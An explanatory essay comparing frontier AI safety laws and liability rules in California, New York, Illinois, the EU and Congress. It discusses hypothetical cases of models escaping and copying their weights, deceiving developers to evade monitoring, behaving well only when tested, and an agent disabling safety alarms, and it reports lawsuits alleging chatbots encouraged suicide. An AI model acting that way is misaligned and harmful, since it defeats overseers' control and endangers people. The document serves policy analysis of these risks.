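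A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters for loss of control because a model could escape before its release. The framework must address the risk that such a model will get around the company's oversight. About every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments.

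SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. This makes the voluntary if-then commitments of 2023 enforceable, but each company still writes its own. Suppose one developer promises to halt training if its model can copy itself, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models can copy themselves and both companies continue training, only the first has clearly broken the law. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, although a vague framework may embarrass them.

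The penalties are too small to change that calculation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the penalty for one violation, about every 26 minutes. Publicity and lawsuits under other laws may matter more. A victim who sues for negligence can show a jury what the developer promised and what it did. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a danger, and lets them sue if the company retaliates.

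The duty of reasonable care survives only in the findings, where legislators write that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and no provision requires developers to take it. The law also has no independent audit requirement. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

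### Near misses that nobody has to report

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrower than SB 1047's. The vetoed bill would have required developers to report any escape of a model, or any action a model took on its own initiative, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft, escape or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

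This leaves a serious gap in a law meant to give early warning. A model could exploit a software flaw, copy itself to an outside server and run there for a week without creating a duty to report, as long as it deceived nobody at the company and hurt no one. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident would be reportable only if it met the test for deception.

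### New York's bill before and after amendment

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also partly answered Newsom's complaint about small models by covering cheaper models trained to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation, if they cost more than $5 million.

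It was more lenient toward developers when people used a model to cause harm. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's, which depends on whether the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm.

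When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced nearly all of the text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

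The amended act goes further than California's in some ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further disclosure rules. Large developers must pay the office's running costs. They also must have a current statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the safety of its models, so the requirement is a form of registration. The licence Altman proposed in 2023, by contrast, would have let an agency refuse permission. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

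Identical definitions make compliance cheaper and give legislators elsewhere a text to copy. Some later bills, including in Illinois, also offer developers liability protection in return for similar disclosures.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "systemic risk" without setting a casualty threshold. A systemic risk has to come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that use the model.

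The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California or New York. Its developer can contest the presumption.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. Yoshua Bengio was one of the three chairs responsible for its safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the compute threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to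 raise the threshold or find a better test.

Every company that signs the Code has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also asks companies to consider whether a harm would be hard or impossible to reverse. The Code comes closest of these texts to the existential-risk framing.

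Under the Code, companies set their own acceptable level of risk, as they do in California. However, they must assess the risks before putting a model on the market and, as CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) explains, keep adding protections and reassessing until the risks are acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. In his veto message, by contrast, Newsom wanted evidence to come before legislation.

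Its incident rules also cover more near misses. A company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The model that runs on an outside server for a week would therefore be reportable in Europe.

The duties on developers of these models began in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces these rules, and victims seeking compensation must rely on separate liability law.

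### One attack under each definition

In a hypothetical attack, criminals give a frontier model the goal of extorting money from an electricity company and leave it running unsupervised. The model breaks into the grid's control systems and causes a long blackout. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage comes to $700 million.

SB 1047's definition covers the attack because the damage is above $500 million, so no court would have to decide whether 60 deaths are "mass casualties". SB 53 covers it because more than 50 people have died, even though the damage is below that law's threshold. The RAISE Act as passed does not cover it, because the deaths and the damage are both below its thresholds. In Europe, large-scale cyberattacks are one of the four risks that companies have to assess, whatever the number of deaths.

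The result also depends on how the attack happens. In the second column below, the criminals direct every step and the model gives them precise instructions. In the third, they release a chemical weapon that they made with the model's expert help. The deaths and the damage stay the same.

| Law | Model attacks the grid unsupervised | Criminals direct the attack on the grid | Chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
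| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Uncertain |
| RAISE Act as passed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Beyond its numerical threshold, SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If the criminals supervise the attack, none of these conditions is met and the 60 deaths do not qualify. It is unclear whether SB 1047 would cover the chemical weapon, because its $500 million alternative does not apply to that kind of attack. For the bill to apply, a court would have to treat 60 deaths as mass casualties or find the harm comparable in severity.

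At about $13 million a life, the attack does $1.48 billion of harm, including $780 million for the lives lost. That total exceeds the $1 billion damage threshold in the RAISE Act as passed, but the attack falls short because the Act did not combine deaths with damage. An attack that killed 99 people and destroyed $999 million of property would also fall short.

Even if the attack fell short of the threshold in that text, the developer would still have had to report it within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of a larger disaster, and a prosecutor could have used it as evidence that releasing the model was unreasonable. Under SB 53, by contrast, the attack would qualify as a catastrophe, but a developer that had followed its framework and reported the attack on time would owe no penalty, while one that had ignored its framework would owe up to $1 million per violation. The families would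 have to sue under ordinary tort law.

### Fifty deaths and eight billion

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as SB 53's threshold of 50, which a ferry accident can exceed. It is therefore unclear whether these laws address a small version of the extinction problem or a different problem.

The threshold of more than 50 deaths can work as a proxy for extinction risk because any risk of killing eight billion people is also a risk of killing more than 50. The law also restricts how the harm must happen, which excludes a ferry accident but includes several events that worry people who fear extinction, such as a model evading its developer's control. A developer testing whether its model can do this runs much the same test whether it is worried about 50 deaths or eight billion. Like an if-then commitment, the law can win support from people who disagree about the chance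 of extinction, and a court can count deaths without hearing expert evidence on human extinction.

But SB 53 applies only to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the risk with the most expected deaths may be too improbable to qualify. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 60 people amounts to 0.6 expected deaths, while a one in 100,000 chance of human extinction amounts to 80,000. A developer's lawyers would take the risk of the attack seriously but might well advise that the extinction risk was not material, and nothing in SB 53 would make the developer spend more on the extinction risk.

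Some existential catastrophes would also never meet the definition. Greaves's example of a regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world might involve no single incident that kills 50 people. Kasirzadeh describes a gradual collapse that is not caused by any single incident. The EU's Code handles these cases better because its definition of loss of control does not require deaths, and it has companies consider concentration of power and damage to democracy when they look for other risks.

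The threshold is a reasonable proxy for sudden disasters but a poor one for disasters that are gradual or cause no casualties. The number matters less than the dispute suggests. The earlier version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee analysed set the threshold at more than 100 people. Halving it brought smaller disasters under the law but made no difference to extinction, which far exceeds either figure. Losing the audits mattered more, because an outside auditor might notice a danger that the developer had missed or chosen to ignore.

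SB 53's weaker remedy is a bigger problem for anyone worried about extinction. A developer would comply with SB 53 if it honestly published a 5% estimate of the chance that its next model would kill everyone, described its precautions, followed them and released the model. Under SB 1047 or the RAISE Act as passed, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release.

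## Liability law for ordinary AI harms, 2022 to 2026

The frontier AI laws left compensation to ordinary liability law, which was also changing. The European Union rewrote its rules on defective products to cover software, and American families sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in chatbots. Both efforts deal with injuries to identifiable people and do not depend on a belief that AI could cause extinction. Critics who call extinction a distraction want lawmakers to focus on such injuries.

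### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have made fault easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and presumed causation under certain conditions. The directive would not have made developers strictly liable, which the Future of Life Institute asked for that November.

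Suppose an AI system misses a patient's tumour, and she can show that its developer skipped a legally required check of the training data. She would normally also have to prove that skipping the check caused the error, which might mean explaining the inner workings of a neural network. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that skipping the check had probably influenced the result, and that the result had harmed her. The developer could then have tried to prove otherwise.

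The proposed AI Liability Directive never had secure support. The European Parliament's consumer protection committee considered it "premature and unnecessary" (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Axel Voss, the German member responsible for the proposal, worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules but saw enough gaps in them to continue (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). On 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, 2025). Three weeks later the Commission listed it for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October.

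The announcement followed J.D. Vance's criticism of European regulation at the Paris summit. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before the summit either. The EU also adopted a stricter product liability law, so Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) is only partly right to describe an "inversion" from reforming liability to regulating in advance.

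### Software as a product

The revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), classes software as a product however a company supplies it, including models that customers use over the internet. It classes AI developers as manufacturers, and if a developer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

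A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, including by careless users and children, and whether it can keep learning after release. A company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in its warnings.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover privacy violations, discrimination, purely financial losses, or damage to property used only for work. Only individuals can claim compensation, though somebody else may sue on their behalf.

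Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
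- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The last rule may matter most for AI. Suppose a national court normally has to be about 90% sure, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that a chatbot's design caused an injury. The claimant would lose under the usual standard, but under the directive the court would presume causation and the company would have to rebut it.

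The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older models stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update changes them substantially. Many governments were late to write the new directive into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and on 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not even published a draft. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI as products too. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

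### The chatbot death suits

American plaintiffs have had to argue for the same result case by case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued its two founders and Google. She argued that Character Technologies had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn its users.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims over design and warnings proceed and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also kept Google and the founders in the case, a point Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law emphasised.

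Lawyers disagree about whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated it as one because the claims concerned its design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The ruling was preliminary, the parties settled before the court reached the merits, and other courts do not have to follow it.

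The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the chatbot, points out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and says he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way the company programmed it to act.

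On 3 February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others. In their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI made users psychologically dependent by giving ChatGPT a lasting memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with whatever they felt. Five of the eight cases in the petition concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's law against encouraging suicide.

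The plaintiffs are suing over ChatGPT's design rather than particular sentences, hoping to avoid defences based on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The design theory also supports the claim that ChatGPT is a product, whereas OpenAI calls it a "software based service". In litigation over social media, a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. A similar ruling on ChatGPT would remove the strict liability claims without ending the lawsuits.

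The litigation is growing. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the cases could take years. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits.

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products. Both senators had taken part in the 2023 Senate hearing, and the bill is close to what Hawley suggested there when he asked why people should not simply be able to sue. It would let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Businesses that use somebody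 else's system would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or misused it. The bill has no catastrophe threshold, so it would apply to a single death as well as to mass casualties.

### When a criminal uses the model

If a malicious user caused a catastrophe with an AI model, the user's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability to the victims in Europe. But the victims would first have to show that the model was defective. They would have a good argument if the model gave expert help with a chemical weapon because its safeguards were easy to bypass, but probably not if it wrote ordinary code that the user misused. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, although such a model might be the easiest for a criminal to modify.

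US courts are less willing to hold a company responsible for somebody else's crime, and whether the crime was foreseeable is usually crucial. One of the 12 California cases will test this. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. His own estate is suing in federal court, claiming that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss his estate's case as a duplicate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the suicide and whether it caused the mother's death were partly separate questions, but he did not decide either.

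In Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her sues for negligent entrustment, among other claims. Negligent entrustment is the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. The court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended while it considered a longer ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Courts can therefore sometimes use ordinary liability law to act before harm occurs, but only if somebody identifies the dangerous user and asks them to intervene, which nobody can do if a group plans an attack in secret.

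Even if the crime was foreseeable, victims must show that the model made a difference. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide many of the negligence and wrongful-death claims. If the attackers could have got the same help from a rival model, the developer will argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

### When the model acts alone

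The European directive is more promising for cases where an autonomous agent causes harm. Under its preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this causes, so a developer that sells an agent could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody had told the agent to attack a bank.

The developer would have a better defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. If an agent has learned to behave well whenever it detects a test, and no known test can expose this, the developer could argue that the defect was undiscoverable. The victims could answer that the defect was the agent's capacity for unpredictable behaviour, which everybody knew about. Courts will have to choose between these arguments, unless a country removes the defence for AI, which the directive allows under strict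 conditions. The defence is likely to help developers most with the hidden dangers that make people worry about loss of control.

A violation of the EU's AI Act might strengthen the victims' case. If a court treated the Act's duty to assess systemic risks as a mandatory product safety rule, a developer that had ignored the risk of loss of control would face a presumption that its agent was defective. Safety rules would then also make liability more effective.

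None of this would help victims much if a model escaped from a laboratory before its release. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive's preamble extends this exemption to products that leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, which probably includes a stolen model. Victims could still sue for negligence under national law, but without these presumptions.

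### How much of the damage the developer pays for

In the hypothetical attack on a power grid under the frontier laws, 60 people die and the other damage comes to $700 million. Suppose $500 million of that damage falls on businesses and $200 million on household property, and courts award $1 million for each death. The directive would make the developer pay $260 million, which covers the deaths and the household property. Businesses would have to rely on contracts or other liability rules. If each life is valued at $13 million, the attack did $1.48 billion of harm, so the developer would pay for about 18% of it under the directive, even if it could afford the whole sum.

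American law also has gaps. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq. Years of manipulation by an AI system that weakened people's judgment or their trust in elections might therefore not support a product liability claim.

The judgment-proof problem hardly arises in the chatbot cases. Fifty awards of $100 million each would total $5 billion, which the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets could pay, but a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt it. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. It allows, but does not require, governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims whose defendant is insolvent.

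The directive also forbids EU countries to cap a company's liability for these claims, so they could not offer developers such a cap in return for insurance or safety certificates. It leaves nuclear accidents to the international nuclear conventions but makes no similar exception for AI. Tran thinks national liability law is poorly suited to AI catastrophes in any case, because the damage would exceed what any single state could manage. Even a small claim can be difficult across borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go ahead.

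### Whether lawsuits over small harms prevent large ones

A developer that expects to pay for ordinary injuries may take precautions that also prevent catastrophes. Suppose the $50 billion developer, with its 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, also expects to pay $1 billion for ordinary injuries. The table compares three precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Saving on ordinary claims | Saving on the catastrophe | Does the firm take it? |
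|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that detects many kinds of misuse and halves the catastrophic risk | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.25 billion | Yes |
| Containment that only stops models escaping and halves the catastrophic risk | $0.4 billion | $0 | $0.25 billion | No |
| Filters for conversations about self-harm | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0 | Yes |

Without the ordinary claims, the firm would refuse the $0.4 billion monitoring, because it would save the firm only $0.25 billion. With them, the firm pays for the monitoring, which reduces the expected harm from the catastrophe by $5 billion. In this example, a lawsuit about individual injuries reduces extreme risk more than the threat of a trillion-dollar claim does. But the firm still refuses the containment, which would reduce the expected harm just as much.

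The effect of liability for ordinary harms on extreme risk depends on how many precautions reduce both. Monitoring accounts, keeping logs, testing before release and being able to withdraw a model plausibly do so. Securing laboratories and testing whether a model is hiding its abilities are less likely to reduce claims from chatbot users. If a developer has a fixed safety budget, lawsuits might lead it to move staff away from this work.

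OpenAI's response to the Raine case fits the narrower expectation. According to Thubron, the company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later. This is evidence that a lawsuit can change the behaviour it is about, but not that the company became more careful about models that copy themselves or attack computer networks.

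Ordinary liability is still worth having because it compensates people, and it probably reduces extreme risk somewhat where small and large failures have the same cause. When a court orders a developer to disclose its safety tests in a case about one death, the disclosure may also reveal that managers ignored warnings about much larger dangers. But Garcia's case settled, and the chat logs in OpenAI's response to the Raines are sealed, so regulators cannot count on lawsuits to make such evidence public.

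## Bills that trade liability protection for disclosure or audits, 2025 to 2026

Legislators can get safety information from developers without waiting for lawsuits to expose it, either by ordering developers to publish it, as California did in SB 53, or by offering something in return. Several bills in 2025 and 2026 offered a liability shield, which protects a developer from damages if it meets stated conditions. The most disputed was Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

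Illinois's SB 3444 used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. The RAISE Act would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale, while under SB 3444 a developer that carelessly caused such harm could have avoided paying damages.

### What SB 3444 asked of developers

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois SB 3444, 2026) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

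A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report at release, summarising its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

The bill set no minimum standard for the protocol. A developer had to explain "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could have answered that it would use none. It had to summarise the "potential actions" it might take if a model crossed a danger threshold, but did not have to promise any of them. It had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so on a literal reading, a developer that stopped monitoring its model the day after release would have kept its protection.

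A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to the European Union's Code of Practice or by letting a US federal agency study its models. The European option was more demanding because the Code normally requires independent testing, but a developer could choose whichever option was easiest.

### One careless release, two sizes of disaster

In a hypothetical case, a city water company leaves an AI agent in charge of its treatment plant overnight. The agent switches off safety alarms to meet an efficiency target, and 150 people die from contaminated water. A person who did the same would probably have committed a crime, so the deaths count as a critical harm.

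The developer of the underlying model was careless because it skipped a test that its competitors run and that would have revealed the problem. It was not reckless, because it didn't know that the model might disable alarms. It also followed its published protocol, which never mentioned the test.

Suppose the families can prove negligence, courts award $1 million for each death, nobody else is seriously injured and there is little property damage. The table shows what the developer would pay for the same carelessness at different death tolls.

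| Deaths | Under ordinary negligence | With SB 3444's shield |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 99 | $99 million | $99 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $0 |
| 150 | $150 million | $0 |

The families of 20 victims would recover $20 million, while the families of 150 victims would recover nothing from the developer. They could still sue the water company, which the bill did not protect. But the company may have fewer assets than the developer, and if it reasonably relied on the developer's reports, it may not have been negligent.

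The shield also distorts the choice of precautions. If the release carries a 1% risk of the 150-death accident, a $1 million test that eliminates the risk saves the developer $1.5 million in expected damages under negligence, but nothing with the shield. A 1% risk of the 20-death accident still costs the developer $200,000 in expected damages, so it has a financial reason to prevent the smaller accident but not the larger one. An emergency cut-off that reduced the deaths from 150 to 60 would even raise the developer's damages from zero to $60 million. The law should not penalize a developer for saving lives, even if its managers would surely not want more people to die.

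In court, each side would have had to argue the opposite of its usual position on how serious the injuries were. If 90 people died and 15 were injured, the developer's lawyers would want to show that at least ten of the injuries were serious, and the victims' lawyers would want to show that fewer than ten were.

SB 3444 could have reduced a developer's liability to zero at 100 casualties, even though the victims' families, the courts and a solvent developer would still exist. Extinction would also reduce liability to zero, because nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages.

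### OpenAI's support and its later testimony

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (April 2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

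Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to SB 3444's requirement of intent or recklessness because the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. She was describing strict liability, which courts have not yet clearly applied to AI developers. Negligence is the fairer comparison, but the bill's standard would have been weaker than that too. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

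In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, in the newsletter Transformer, published parts of the testimony. She wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and could lead towards national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people took this as an endorsement.

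This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 made publication a condition of the liability shield rather than a requirement, so a developer that published nothing would have lost only its protection. The only violation the text defines is a false or misleading certificate about an agreement with a federal agency. Without the shield, the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. The sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

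The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB3444 four times but never voted on the bill. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) returned the bill on 22 May to the Assignments committee, where it had started.

### Audits without a shield

Illinois then enacted a different bill, SB 315. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", the Illinois Senate Democrats reported. Both Illinois bills dealt with catastrophe, but they treated developers' liability in opposite ways.

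Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) copies most of its definitions from California's SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. From 2028, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

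The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

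SB 315 leaves existing legal rights in place. Families in the water case could still sue for negligence, whether 20 or 150 people had died, and could ask a court to order disclosure of the full audit report. The act gives them no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can sue for its main penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a required statement about its ownership and contacts.

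An earlier version of the bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, physical injury or severe emotional distress, according to Munis. Anthropic supported that version. The final act omits the provision, so Illinois's frontier law neither extends nor limits liability.

The audits check whether developers keep their promises, without assessing whether those promises are good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes them as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". If the developer in the water case had never promised to test whether its model would disable alarms, an auditor could find that it had complied fully. Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise a client that can hire another auditor next year, even if this year's fee is safe.

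Still, giving an outsider access to internal records is an improvement on SB 53, under which the public mostly has to trust what developers say. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while a trade group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

### The federal RISE Act

A year earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a narrower exchange in Congress. VentureBeat (2025) described hers as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a requirement that they disclose how their models work.

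The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The bill's findings mention superintelligence and AI systems that may affect "the future of human civilization", but the protection concerns everyday mistakes. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and would do little about a model that escapes or helps a terrorist, because neither case involves a professional serving a client.

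Suppose a radiologist relies on a model that misses a tumour. Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the patient could sue only the radiologist if the developer had met the disclosure conditions and was not reckless. The professional is supposed to catch such errors, and Lummis argued that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). But if the radiologist took reasonable care and still missed the tumour, the patient might get nothing, even if the developer had been careless.

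The RISE Act requires more than SB 3444 did. A developer would have to publish its model's known failures, the standing instructions it gives the model, and the guidance it gives to people who rate the model's answers during training. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update these documents after finding a serious new failure, and would lose its liability protection for any harm that resulted from missing this deadline.

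Lummis's bill is a better bargain than SB 3444 because the information goes to somebody who can use it. A radiologist who reads that a model often misses small tumours can look for them herself, whereas the people drinking the city's water could do nothing with a transparency report under SB 3444. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for Lummis's bill and no action after its introduction.

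### Whether a shield can be worth its price

A liability shield for developers that disclose their risks would partly address Ramakrishnan's complaint that liability discourages disclosure, because developers would have less reason to hide alarming test results. It could also make the law more predictable than a duty of reasonable care, since a developer that met a list of published conditions would know that the shield applied.

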